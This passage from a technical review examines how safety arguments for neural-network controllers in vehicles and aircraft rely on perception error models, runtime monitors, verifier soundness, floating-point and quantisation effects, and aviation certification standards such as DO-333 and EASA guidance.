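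Measured frequencies are themselves uncertain. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, replace them with intervals for a braking system whose detector sometimes misses the obstacle:

1. Divide the distances to the obstacle into bins.
2. Calculate a confidence interval for the detection rate in each bin, strict enough that all the intervals are correct together with the desired confidence.
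3. Widen each interval by an estimate of how much the detection rate changes from one end of the bin to the other.
4. Have a model checker find the lowest probability of safety for any detection rates within the intervals.

For 95 percent overall confidence with 20 bins, each bin's interval needs 99.75 percent confidence. If the detector finds the obstacle in all 200 images of one bin, the lower limit for that bin is 96.7 percent. If the detection rate also changes by an estimated 2 percentage points across the bin, the limit falls to 94.7 percent. In a simulated test where the researchers knew the true detection rates, the resulting range contained the observed probability of safety for every bin size they tried. Without step 3, it did so only for very small bins. The estimate in step 3 comes from a fitted curve, and the guarantee assumes that this curve does not understate the change.

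In all these models, the chance of an error at each step depends only on the current state, so the models leave out the dependence between successive frames. If a detector misses an obstacle in 5.3 percent of frames and the misses are independent, the probability of five misses in a row is about four in ten million. If the detector misses the obstacle because it is a dark car at night, the first miss makes the next four likely, and the probability of five in a row could be close to 5.3 percent.

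Moving the system to a new environment requires new evidence. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) build a similar interval model in one environment, then use data from a second to calculate the probability that its error rates fall within the model's intervals. The result is a nested claim that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system is safe in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β.

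They calculate a confidence for each state of the system and recommend the median as the overall figure, because states with little data make the minimum very low. But half of the states can have lower confidence than the median, and a vehicle may spend most of its time in those. Even the minimum is too high, since the proof holds only if every state fits at once. If 100 states each fit independently with probability 0.99, the probability that all of them fit is 0.37.

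### Limits on the perception error

A perception contract works in the opposite direction. Engineers first work out how much perception error the rest of the system can tolerate, then check whether the perception network stays within that limit. Suppose the car in the braking example begins to brake when its camera network estimates the distance as 20 metres. On a dry road the car needs 12.5 metres to stop, so it stops in time as long as the network never overestimates the distance by more than 7.5 metres. On the wet road it needs 20.8 metres, so it would not stop in time even with a perfect estimate. The contract therefore depends on the plant model.

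A proof about the controller and the car can establish that meeting the contract is sufficient to prevent a collision, but engineers have to measure whether the camera network meets it. Watson and colleagues point out that contracts alone do not quantify safety when the network does not meet them. Engineers can use statistics to estimate it. If they record 299 independent approaches and the overestimate never exceeds 7.5 metres, they can be 95 percent confident that at least 99 percent of approaches under the same conditions meet the contract, and so end without a collision.

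The score has to be the largest error in a whole approach. If the engineers show only that 99 percent of individual frames meet the limit, up to half of all approaches could still contain a frame that exceeds it, because an approach of 2.5 seconds at 20 frames per second has 50 frames.

Conformal prediction can also extend a proof about generated images to a real system with a camera. Engineers start the real and simulated systems from the same randomly chosen states and record the largest gap between their paths. If the gap is at most 1 metre with 99 percent probability, and the proof shows that the simulated aircraft stays at least 1.5 metres from the runway's edge, then the real aircraft stays on the runway with at least 99 percent probability. This claim applies only to a starting state drawn at random in the same way, whereas the original proof covered every starting state.

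Each treatment of the camera thus leads to a different final claim:

| Treatment | Proved | Estimated | Final claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images | The loop is safe for every image that the generator can produce | Whether those images include the real ones | Never, if the generator covers the real images |
| Measured error rates | The probability of failure that follows from the rates | The rates | Probability of about p over a set number of steps, in conditions like those of the test images |
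| Intervals for error rates | The lowest probability of safety for any rates in the intervals | Whether the intervals contain the true rates | With 95 percent confidence, safe with probability at least p, in the sampled conditions |
| Contract and recorded approaches | No collision while the error stays within the limit | How often it does | With 95 percent confidence, at least 99 percent of approaches are safe, in the recorded conditions |
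| Conformal bound on the gap | The simulated system keeps a safe margin | How often the gap is smaller than the margin | Safe with probability at least 99 percent from a random start, in the recorded conditions |

### Checking the assumptions during operation

All of these claims depend on conditions, some of which a system can check while it runs. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) derives a list of conditions to monitor from a hazard analysis of a self-parking car. Rain, fog, snow, light and the angle of the sun affect whether the car detects an object, and a wet, snowy or sandy surface affects whether it can brake. During operation, a probabilistic model combines the measured conditions with uncertainty about the network and its training data to estimate safety and how uncertain that estimate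 is.

The limits for such a monitor need as much review as any other specification. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refine theirs with a decision tree trained on simulated drives. Two of the published rules contradict each other. For the same light, visibility and sun angle, one excludes every speed above 43.79 km/h, while the other permits speeds above 56.64 km/h except in very heavy rain.

Some assumptions are difficult to monitor directly. A car cannot check its distance error without a second measurement, for instance from radar. The monitor must also detect a violation early enough for the car to respond. If the car detects the wet road only when it brakes, and its tyres are already at the limit of their grip, it cannot brake any harder. With a rain sensor, the car could slow to 9 m/s in advance.

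The TaxiNet study includes a different kind of monitor, which uses rules that Păsăreanu and colleagues extracted from the network's internal activity. These rules tend to indicate a wrong estimate. If an image triggers a rule, the system rejects it and takes another image, and after ten rejections in a row it aborts. The monitor accepts 82.1 percent of the images. The share of correct headings is 76 percent among accepted images, up from 70 percent without the monitor, so about a quarter of the accepted headings are still wrong. If rejections were independent, ten in a row would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁸. But if bad light causes them, the next nine images will probably be rejected too, and the system will abort far more often.

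A monitor's mistakes enter the safety argument through a short sum. If the proof's other assumptions hold, a collision requires either that the monitored assumption is false and the monitor stays silent, or that the monitor raises an alarm and the backup fails:

P(collision) ≤ P(assumption false and no alarm) + P(alarm and backup fails)

Suppose 5 percent of trips are on wet roads, the monitor misses 2 percent of those, and it gives a false alarm on 1 percent of dry trips. Missed wet roads contribute 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 to the bound. Alarms occur on about 5.9 percent of trips, and if the backup fails on 1 percent of these, they add about 0.0006. The bound is about 0.0016, compared with 0.05 without a monitor. The miss rate has to come from tests on wet roads, because a monitor that never raises an alarm would still be correct on 95 percent of all trips.

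Most proofs have several assumptions, so the system has to combine several monitors. Ruchkin, Ivanov and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2022. They write the conditions for the guarantee as a logical formula, give each assumption a monitor that estimates the probability that it holds, and combine the estimates in a way that suits the formula. In two case studies, the combined monitor was better calibrated than the individual ones, meaning that its probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies.

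The rule for combining the monitors' reports matters because one cause can affect several assumptions. If two monitors each report a 95 percent probability that its own assumption holds, multiplying gives a 90.25 percent probability that both hold, while adding the two 5 percent chances of failure gives at least 90 percent. But rain that both blurs the camera and wets the road makes the two assumptions fail together, and the probability that both hold could then be as high as 95 percent. Even a monitor that is well calibrated over a whole year can be overconfident whenever it rains.

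## Verifier errors and differences between the verified and the deployed network

A safety argument can depend on a false statement about the network even if its plant model is accurate and its monitors are reliable. The verifier may have a bug, or the vehicle's computer may run a slightly different function from the one the verifier analysed. Neither problem would show in the verifier's report.

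### False proofs and false counterexamples

In the hybrid ACAS Xu controller, a false "violated" result only makes the engineers store a box they didn't need, but a false "proved" result can leave a wrong advisory with no stored entry to correct it.

When a verifier wrongly reports "violated", the developer loses some time, but running the network on the supposed counterexample usually exposes the error, and no false statement enters the safety argument. A wrong "proved" can't be checked this way, and it also tends to end the search for faults, since few teams keep looking for counterexamples to a property they believe they have proved.

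The annual verifier competition nevertheless penalises the two errors equally. Under the scoring that Ladner and colleagues describe, a wrong answer loses 15 times as many points as a correct one earns, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if more than 15 in 16 of its guesses are right.

Rounding makes some answers hard to judge. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that met the query's constraints within a small tolerance. Two contradictory answers could then both count as correct, because one tool could prove that no input in the box violates the property while another returned a violating input just outside the box. In 2026 they recomputed every output with one fixed program and applied a stricter rule:

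| Counterexample | Treatment |
|---|---|
| The input lies exactly within the region and the recomputed output violates the property | Full points, and any tool that reported a proof is wrong |
| The input lies exactly within the region and the output comes within 0.0001 of a violation | Full points, but no penalty for tools that reported a proof |
| Any other | Incorrect |

Ladner and colleagues concede that their reference program also rounds, so a borderline case could change category on another computer. In a safety argument, engineers should treat a property as unproved for the deployed program if the network comes within 0.0001 of violating it, unless they have a tighter limit on that program's numerical error.

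### Error counts in the 2026 competition

The competition report lists incorrect results for eight of the thirteen tools in the main track:

| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples | Correct proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 1,639 |
| nnenum | 58 | 683 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 544 |
| ACT | 10 | 799 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 204 |
| CORA | 1 | 878 |
| α,β-CROWN (winner) | 1 | 1,982 |
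| Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright, n2v | None listed | 632 to 1,947 |

These counts combine false proofs with invalid and missing counterexamples, so they do not measure unsoundness. For example, Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug made Agate's counterexamples invalid.

A low error count is also weak evidence of soundness. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for the extremes, and reports "holds" if none of the values it finds violates the property. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", but the competition credited it with 204 correct proofs and recorded two errors. Such a tool can have a low error count without proving anything if most of the properties it accepts are true.

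A verifier can return a false proof only for a false property, so the true properties in a benchmark do not test soundness. Judging by the winner's 1,182 counterexamples, roughly 1,200 of the 3,373 queries have a known violation. If a tool never reports "holds" for any of them, the usual 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 0.25 percent on its chance of returning a false proof for a false property. This limit applies only to violations that some tool can find, because the organisers cannot notice a false proof if every tool misses the counterexample.

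The runner-up, Vibecheck, took two months to develop with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and the report lists no errors for it. Its record is better than those of several older tools, but it would be unwise to cite any of these tools in a safety argument based on its competition record alone.

An engineer also has to record which method produced a result. NNV normally computes sets that contain every possible output, but it has a faster method for large networks that uses conformal prediction and gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

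### Queries with known answers

A more direct way to test a verifier is to give it queries whose answers are known. The 2026 competition included SoundnessBench, a set of 60 queries on two image networks designed to test verifiers. The organisers say they will explore using known answers as the reference where they exist, instead of relying on disagreements between tools.

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, construct networks whose robustness follows from their design. One construction starts with a layer like this:

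z = 1 + max(0, −x) + max(0, x − 1)

For every x between 0 and 1, both ReLUs are zero and z is 1. A network of any depth placed after this layer therefore has a constant output over that range, so its decision cannot change.

Another construction subtracts max(0, s + c) from max(0, s + b), where b is larger than c. The result is never negative, because both terms depend on the same s. A verifier that bounds the two terms separately misses this, as interval bounding did on the small two-input network. The tester can make the query harder without changing the answer by adding more of these pairs.

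Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 such queries, all with the correct answer "robust":

| Verifier | Proved | Wrongly reported a violation | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

They attribute many of the eight false violations to numerical tolerances. Some occurred when the query's radius was 99.9 percent of the largest radius for which the network is robust.

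Some of the answers are less certain than others. For 31 queries, the researchers calculated the largest safe radius with an optimisation solver, which may itself introduce rounding errors. For another 22, they searched numerically for a violation from 50 random starting points and assumed that none existed if they did not find one. This is reasonable evidence, but not a proof like those they give for the other constructions.

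Since all 225 properties are meant to be true, this experiment could not reveal a false proof. Troxell and colleagues found one in a separate test with networks that are known not to be robust. The cause was a simple logical error. To check robustness, a verifier has to ask whether any other class can win. For a three-class network that labels an image as class A, there are two questions:

1. Can class B beat class A anywhere in the region?
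2. Can class C beat class A anywhere in the region?

The verifier should report a proof only if both answers are no. One routine returned only the answer to the last question it checked, so the verifier reported a proof if B could win and C could not. The error occurred only when one preliminary step was switched on. The paper withholds the name of the verifier, whose developers have since fixed the bug.

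This bug had nothing to do with rounding, so even a large safety margin would not have protected an engineer who relied on the result. Rerunning the query with the classes in a different order could have exposed it. ACT has another check that takes little computation. It runs the network on sample inputs and tests whether the values inside the network stay within the bounds ACT has computed. A single value outside its bounds proves that the calculation is unsound.

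Engineers can also run a second verifier, but verifiers often share code. SuperSimple computes its bounds with a library from the team behind α,β-CROWN, and several tools use the commercial solver Gurobi. If a shared component is faulty, both tools may well return the same false proof.

### Proofs that another program can check

A better remedy is to stop relying on the verifier's word. It works as follows:

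1. The verifier searches for a proof in the usual way and records each case it considers.
2. For each case, it also records why no counterexample can exist there.
3. A separate and much simpler program, the proof checker, reads the network, the query and this record.
4. The checker confirms every step. If any step fails, the engineers discard the result.

Bugs in the verifier's search may prevent it from finding a valid proof, but a correct proof checker will not accept an invalid one, however many bugs the search contains.

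The network with two inputs is small enough to show a complete proof. Its hidden units are h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), its output is y = h₁ − h₂, and the property is that y is never negative when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The verifier splits on the second ReLU. In each case, the proof consists of known facts and a multiplier for each fact:

| Case | Multiplier × fact | Sum |
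|---|---|---|
| Second ReLU on (x₁ ≥ x₂) | 1 × (h₁ − x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0) | |
| | 2 × (x₂ ≥ 0) | |
| | 1 × (x₁ − x₂ − h₂ = 0) | h₁ − h₂ ≥ 0 |
| Second ReLU off (x₁ ≤ x₂) | 1 × (h₁ ≥ 0) | |
| | −1 × (h₂ = 0) | h₁ − h₂ ≥ 0 |

The first fact is true because a ReLU's output is never smaller than its input. The checker confirms that the two cases cover every input, that each fact follows from the network or the query, and that no inequality has a negative multiplier. It then multiplies each inequality by its multiplier and adds the results in each case. Both sums show that y is at least zero, so no counterexample exists.

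Farkas' lemma guarantees that every contradictory set of linear constraints has multipliers that prove the contradiction. A checker needs only arithmetic to verify them, even if finding them took a long search.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) uses proofs of this kind for larger networks. Each proof has a tree of case splits, with a list of multipliers at the end of every branch. It also contains lemmas, which are tighter limits the verifier derives along the way. For example, if max(0, b) is at most 5, then b is at most 5. This step does not follow from linear arithmetic alone, so the checker needs a separate rule for it.

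Some things still have to be taken on trust:

- The checker is correct, including its own arithmetic.
- The equations that it reads describe the right network.
- The query expresses the intended property.
- The network in service behaves like one that computes with exact real numbers.

A checker that received the whole robustness query would catch the bug with the classes, because it would reject a proof with no case for class B. But Isac and colleagues split each robustness query for a ten-class digit network into nine queries, one for each wrong class. If a safety argument uses nine separate proofs, somebody has to confirm that all nine are present.

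### The cost of checkable proofs

The main difficulty with these proofs is their size. On the ACAS Xu networks, the proof-producing version of the verifier Marabou needed an average of 302,021 lists of multipliers per proof. Of 180 queries, 57 failed because they used up 16 gigabytes of memory.

Isac and colleagues reduced the proofs by removing lemmas that the final argument does not use. They also removed lemmas that tightened a limit more than the argument needed. For the ACAS Xu queries that every version of the method solved, the averages were:

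| | Original | After removing unnecessary lemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of multipliers | 302,021 | 52,890 |
| Verification time | 266 s | 295 s |
| Checking time | 66 s | 8 s |

The simplest version, which removes only unused lemmas, eliminated all the memory failures and raised the number of completed proofs from 82 to 107. Another 29 queries reached the five-hour time limit.

The preferred method reduced proof size by 37 to 82 percent across six sets of queries. Verification took 7 to 20 percent longer on most of the sets than with a verifier that already records proofs, so these figures do not show the full slowdown of replacing an ordinary verifier with a proof-producing one.

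On the digit network, checking the original proofs took an average of 1,633 seconds, longer than the 1,278 seconds needed to find them. Removing lemmas cut the checking time to between 266 and 456 seconds, depending on the method. The network has seven layers of 250 ReLUs. The researchers chose competition benchmarks that proof-producing Marabou could handle, and modern image networks with millions of parameters are far beyond this scale.

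The experiments used the checker built into Marabou, so they measure computational overhead but do not demonstrate a fully independent check. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. For a small control network in a safety-critical system, there is little reason to wait for the competition to require them, since the overhead is already acceptable for many ACAS Xu queries.

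### Rounding and the order of additions

Even a checked proof usually concerns a network that computes with exact real numbers. A computer stores numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds after almost every operation. The common double-precision format has 53 significant binary digits. Just above 2⁵³, or 9,007,199,254,740,992, it can represent only every second whole number. With the usual rounding rule,

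(2⁵³ + 1) + 1 = 2⁵³

2⁵³ + (1 + 1) = 2⁵³ + 2

Double-precision arithmetic cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1, so when the computer evaluates (2⁵³ + 1) + 1, it rounds back to 2⁵³ after each addition. When it evaluates 2⁵³ + (1 + 1), it adds the two small numbers first and gets the exact answer, 2⁵³ + 2. The two expressions are equal in ordinary mathematics, but the computer's results differ by 2.

Networks rarely contain such large numbers, but smaller versions of this effect occur in every long sum. The order of the additions depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the program handles at once. On parallel hardware, it can vary from one run to the next. Manino and colleagues point out that ONNX, the standard file format for exchanging networks, does not prescribe an order, so one network file corresponds to many slightly different programs.

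In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's output in exact arithmetic. They call it practically sound if those bounds contain every output that the deployed program can produce.

The sum above shows how a verifier can have only theoretical soundness. If the verifier adds in the second order, it computes the exact result, so its lower and upper bounds are both 2⁵³ + 2. But a program that adds in the first order outputs 2⁵³, which lies outside these bounds. Verifying in exact arithmetic would not help, because the bounds would still describe the exact network.

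None of the verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested was practically sound on networks designed to exploit the difference between the verified and the deployed network. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network by accident, so a safety argument should also establish who trained the network and who could have altered it.

Szász and colleagues also prove that interval bounds are practically sound if the program always uses the same order of operations and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding. When the order can vary, it is hard to find one that gives safe bounds for all the others. For example, adding the numbers from largest to smallest does not always give them.

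Rounding can also make an increasing function decrease. In exact arithmetic, the function x / (|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of a ReLU, always rises as x rises. In a single-precision example from Manino and colleagues, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. A proof that an estimate never moves in the wrong direction can therefore be true of the exact network and false of the program. A maintenance planner would not care about an error of six parts in a hundred million, but a safety argument should then claim that the estimate "never rises by more than a stated tolerance" instead of "never rises".

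### Adding a margin for rounding

If the deployed program's output always stays close to that of the exact network, a proof with enough room to spare still applies. Let f be the network that the verifier analysed and f̂ the function that the program computes, and suppose that no output differs by more than e:

|f̂(x) − f(x)| ≤ e for every x in X

A proof that f is at most U then shows that f̂ is at most U + e. In the bearing example, the argument therefore holds for any numerical error smaller than the 20-hour gap between the proved limit and the replacement threshold. For a classifier, the highest score must exceed every other score by more than 2e, because it may fall by e while another score rises by e.

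Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, calculates such margins for robustness. The method starts with a number L that limits how fast one class's lead over another can change as the input moves. If the lead at an input is m, then the class cannot change within distance ε in exact arithmetic as long as

m > L × ε

Distance here is the ordinary straight-line distance between two images, not the largest change in any one pixel. Murray adds an allowance E for rounding, both at the original input and at every other input within the distance:

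m > L × ε + E

Suppose that m is 2, L is 5 and ε is 0.3. The lead can shrink by at most 1.5, which leaves 0.5 to cover rounding. The input passes if E is 0.02 and fails if E is 0.6.

The allowance is necessary even when the software that checks the first condition has itself been formally verified. Murray used such a program and found inputs that it declared robust even though the running network gave a different answer within the stated distance. The distances were too small to matter in practice in single precision, but some were large enough to matter in half precision, which has only about three decimal digits.

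On complete test sets in single precision, the allowance had very different effects:

| Test set | Images that pass in exact arithmetic | Images that pass with the allowance | Average increase in the required lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 4% |
| Fashion MNIST clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 9% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.12% | 18.90% | 109% |

The CIFAR-10 network probably doesn't make rounding errors large enough to justify such a loss. The allowance assumes that every rounding error is as large as possible and in the same direction, and it grows with the number of inputs. Murray reduces it by running the network on each test image in both single and double precision and measuring the actual difference. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the loss in certified accuracy to about 10 percentage points. The measurement applies only to the test image, so the method still needs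 a worst-case allowance for the images around it.

In half precision, no test image passed. The worst-case relative error of a long sum is roughly the number of terms times the rounding error of one operation. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and one half-precision operation can be wrong by about 1 part in 2,048, so the possible error is 150 percent of the sum, which makes the error limit useless. The method therefore gives no certificates at low precision, where rounding is most dangerous, and this leaves a gap in the available evidence.

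Murray confirmed the theory using Rocq, a program for checking mathematical proofs. The Python program that applies the theory has been carefully reviewed but not proved correct in this way. The theory also assumes standard rounding throughout, which some processors don't follow. For example, some replace very small numbers with zero.

### Verifying the program itself

Engineers can avoid estimating the difference between the network and the program by verifying the program. Manino and colleagues tested how well this works with general-purpose software verifiers, which analyse code written in the programming language C. For a complete network, the procedure is:

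1. Convert the network file to C, which fixes the order of operations and the precision.
2. Write the input region as a condition at the start of the program.
3. Write the required output as a condition at the end.
4. Ask the software verifier whether the program can ever violate the condition at the end.

They assembled 912 such programs, from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, and ran eight verifiers for up to 15 minutes of processor time on each. Most of the correct answers were known in advance, from the construction of the program or from exhaustive testing. On average, a verifier gave the correct answer for 11 percent of the programs, a wrong answer for 3 percent, and an inconclusive result for the remaining 86 percent.

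On average, the verifiers gave a definite answer for only 14 percent of the programs and a wrong answer for 3 percent, so about one definite answer in five was wrong. An engineer should check such an answer in another way before using it as evidence. The tools also could not reliably handle more than one network layer at a time. Supplying them with code for the mathematical functions that the networks use made little difference.

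The conversion to C changed some results. Of 208 queries for which neural network verifiers had found counterexamples, two had to be left out because none of their counterexamples violated the property in the C version. Presumably a property can also be true of the exact network but false of the C version.

Software verifiers have improved, though not steadily, since Manino and colleagues published an earlier version of these tests in 2023. For now, they are probably best used on small pieces of the program, such as the code that scales an input. Engineers don't need a verifier for a function with one single-precision input, because a computer that tests 100 million inputs a second can try all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible inputs in 43 seconds.

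### Quantised networks

Developers often quantise a network before deployment, which means storing its numbers with fewer digits, for instance as 8-bit integers. This saves memory and time but changes the network far more than ordinary rounding does.

A small change to a network can invalidate a proof about it. The output of the network with two inputs is never negative, but it is exactly zero when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. If quantisation changes one weight by 1 percent, so that the second hidden unit becomes max(0, 1.01x₁ − x₂), the output at that point is 1 − 1.01 = −0.01. The property is now false, although the network's outputs have barely changed.

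The simplest response is to verify the quantised network instead of the original. If only the stored weights have changed, existing verifiers can analyse the result as an ordinary network with different constants. If the program also rounds the values passed between layers, the verifier has to model that rounding. According to Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT supports the floor function, which rounds down to a whole number.

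Engineers can also keep the original proof and find a bound e on the difference between the outputs of the verified and deployed networks. They can use a VNN-LIB 2.0 query to check whether the outputs ever differ by more than e. Comparing the networks on test data is easier but only estimates the largest difference, which may occur at an input that nobody tested.

Integer arithmetic has an advantage for verification because the order of additions does not affect the result, as long as every total fits in the available space. The product of two signed 8-bit integers is at most 16,384 in magnitude, so a 32-bit total has room for 131,071 such products, and a layer with a few thousand inputs cannot overflow it.

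The advantage disappears if the hardware caps totals at a maximum, because the result can then depend on the order of the operations. With a limit of 127, (100 + 50) − 60 becomes 127 − 60 = 67, but 100 + (50 − 60) is 90. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which represents fractions with scaled integers, as a promising way to achieve soundness in practice because its rounding error is strictly bounded.

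### Compilers and pre-processing

A compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a processor, can change the arithmetic again. Many processors can multiply two numbers and add a third in one operation that rounds only once. On a computer that keeps three decimal digits, 1.01 × 1.01 rounds to 1.02, and subtracting 1.02 leaves 0. The combined operation subtracts 1.02 from the exact product, 1.0201, and gives 0.0001. Some settings also let the compiler reorder sums. A proof about the C code therefore applies to the running program only if the compiler preserves the arithmetic the code specifies.

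Errors in pre-processing can be much larger than rounding errors. Suppose an intruder is 1,650 feet away, but a sensor sends the distance to an ACAS Xu program in metres (503) and the program reads it as feet. The scaled distance becomes −0.3201 instead of −0.3010. This puts the input outside the verified box for "directly ahead and closing", and the network responds as if the intruder were 503 feet away. A camera system can fail similarly if the program swaps the red and blue values of every pixel.

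Post-processing can also introduce errors. A program that picked the highest ACAS Xu score instead of the lowest would choose the advisory that the network ranks last. Manino and colleagues recall that an error in converting between number types led to the loss of a $370 million rocket.

Engineers can include simple pre-processing in the proof. Subtracting one constant and dividing by another is the same kind of operation a network layer performs, so they can add the scaling to the front of the network and write the query in feet. The proof then covers the scaling constants, but it cannot establish that the sensor supplies feet. That requires testing the complete system with known distances.

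### Fixing the execution environment

An engineer who wants a proof to apply to one particular program has to keep that program from changing. The engineer should record the weights, the pre-processing code, the compiler and its settings, the mathematical library, the processor, and the number of inputs handled at once. Running a small network on one input at a time on a single processor core is practical and fixes the order of operations. The networks for ACAS Xu have only about 13,000 parameters each, so the loss of speed should be small. A large camera network may need parallel hardware to keep up with the video, and the safety argument then has to cover every order in which that hardware can perform the operations.

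The team should also run a set of stored inputs on the real computer and compare the outputs with those of the verified network. These tests can't prove that the difference always stays below e, but a larger difference on any input shows that something is wrong. They are good at exposing swapped colour channels, wrong units and outdated weights, because these errors affect almost every input.

Unlike retraining, a change to the software around the network does not always require a new proof. If a compiler update changes the last digits of some outputs, the original proof still applies as long as engineers can show that the difference is smaller than the margin.

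## What standards and regulators ask of formal evidence

Even a checked proof about the exact program on the flight computer cannot replace other evidence unless a regulator accepts it. Aviation already has rules for using proofs this way, but they were written for conventional software, where people write requirements and then write code to meet them.

### Proofs about conventional avionics software

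Aviation authorities in the United States and Europe accept the standard DO-178C as a way to show that avionics software meets its requirements. The software gets a level, from A (catastrophic) through D (minor) to E (no effect on safety), based on the worst effect its failure could have. Levels for more severe effects require more evidence.

DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, lets developers replace some tests with formal analysis. They have to:

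- use a notation with a precise mathematical meaning
- justify that the method is sound
- describe and justify every assumption, such as a limit on the range of an input
- check that each formal statement correctly expresses the requirement behind it

Some tests on the target computer remain compulsory, since a proof about source code does not cover the hardware.

Developers normally measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run, because code that no requirement-based test reaches may do something nobody asked for. If proofs replace the tests, DO-333 instead requires developers to show that the set of requirements is complete and that the code contains no unintended data flows or superfluous parts.

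A companion standard, DO-330, covers software tools. A tool needs qualification if it replaces or automates a required activity and nobody checks its output. A verifier that only automates one check would usually need the lowest of five qualification levels. Its users state what it must do and test it in its operating environment, but they don't have to examine how it was built. For level A or B software, the next level up applies if the software's developers also use the proof to justify skipping a different activity. For example, they might remove a runtime check because a proof shows that it can never trigger.

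DO-333 covers the soundness of the method, and DO-330 covers the program that implements it. Both matter for neural networks, because a verifier based on a sound algorithm can still return a false proof due to rounding or a coding error.

DO-330 exempts tools from qualification if somebody checks their output. This favours verifiers that produce checkable proofs, because a developer could qualify the small proof checker instead of the large verifier. EASA (2026) similarly proposes that AI-based tools in aviation organisations may not need qualification if their outputs are fully and independently verified.

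### What carries over to neural networks

Most of the DO-333 requirements make sense for a trained network, but the ones that replace structural coverage are a poor fit:

| DO-333 requirement | Application to a neural network |
|---|---|
| Precise notation | Applies, once the developer has fixed the precision and the order of operations |
| Sound method | Applies, and the method must be sound for the arithmetic of the deployed program |
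| Justified assumptions | Applies, including to the input region and pre-processing |
| Correct formalisation | Applies to inputs with physical units, but camera tasks often have no precise requirement to formalise |
| Complete requirements | Achievable mainly where a full reference, such as a table, already exists |
| No unintended data flow or superfluous code | Has no useful equivalent for the trained weights |

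Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can achieve 100 percent structural coverage of a network, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. Structural coverage therefore cannot reveal unwanted behaviour. Inspecting the weights cannot identify superfluous parts either, because individual weights do not correspond to requirements.

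Proving all ten ACAS Xu properties in *Reluplex* would not satisfy the completeness requirement, because they leave most encounters without any required advisory. The hybrid ACAS Xu controller comes much closer because its reference table defines the acceptable advisories for every box within the fixed speeds.

### EASA's objectives for learned components

EASA's main guidance is a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. It introduces "learning assurance", the planned activities that give confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. Bezzecchi and colleagues and Christensen and colleagues describe several objectives to which a verifier could contribute:

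| Objective | Possible formal evidence | Other evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiable limits on generalisation error (LM-04) | A bound on the error throughout a region with few inputs | Knowledge of the right output between data points, and tests on independent data |
| Stable behaviour under small changes | Local robustness proofs or limits on how far an output moves | Reasons for the size of the change and for the choice of test points |
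| Robustness across the operational design domain, including edge cases | Proofs over regions that contain the edge cases | A hazard analysis that identifies those cases |
| Verification against requirements | Output-range bounds or agreement with a reference | Evidence that the requirements are right |
| No degradation when the trained network becomes a deployed program (LM-06) | A bound on the difference between the two | Tests on the deployed hardware |

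The second column lists evidence a verifier could supply, which EASA has not necessarily agreed to accept. In its ForMuLA project with Collins Aerospace, EASA concluded that formal methods can assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for a set of key objectives. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe formal methods as one of several emerging techniques being explored as acceptable means of compliance. A developer who wants credit for a proof therefore has to get EASA's agreement for the particular project.

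Christensen and colleagues argue that statistical testing alone cannot satisfy the objectives, because no finite test set can establish correctness across a large input space. Developers therefore have a reason to use proofs, but they still need to test. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect that evidence for LM-04 will typically combine extensive tests on varied data with theoretical analysis, such as robustness guarantees.

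EASA also commissioned a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find concrete ways of meeting the objectives. *Artificial Intelligence*, EASA's notice on the final report, lists Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis as the partners. They studied how well data represent operation, what generalisation guarantees are possible, and how robust models and learning algorithms are. They evaluated complex aviation cases, then assessed methods and tools, and proposed a general development pipeline. EASA used the first findings in the second issue of the concept paper.

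According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially accept only applications with no learned component at level A or B, the most critical levels. Being a small part of a larger system does not by itself lower a component's level. Collision avoidance networks would probably be excluded, although they have some of the most thorough proofs of any learned component.

### European rules in preparation

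The concept paper is guidance, and binding rules are still in preparation. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

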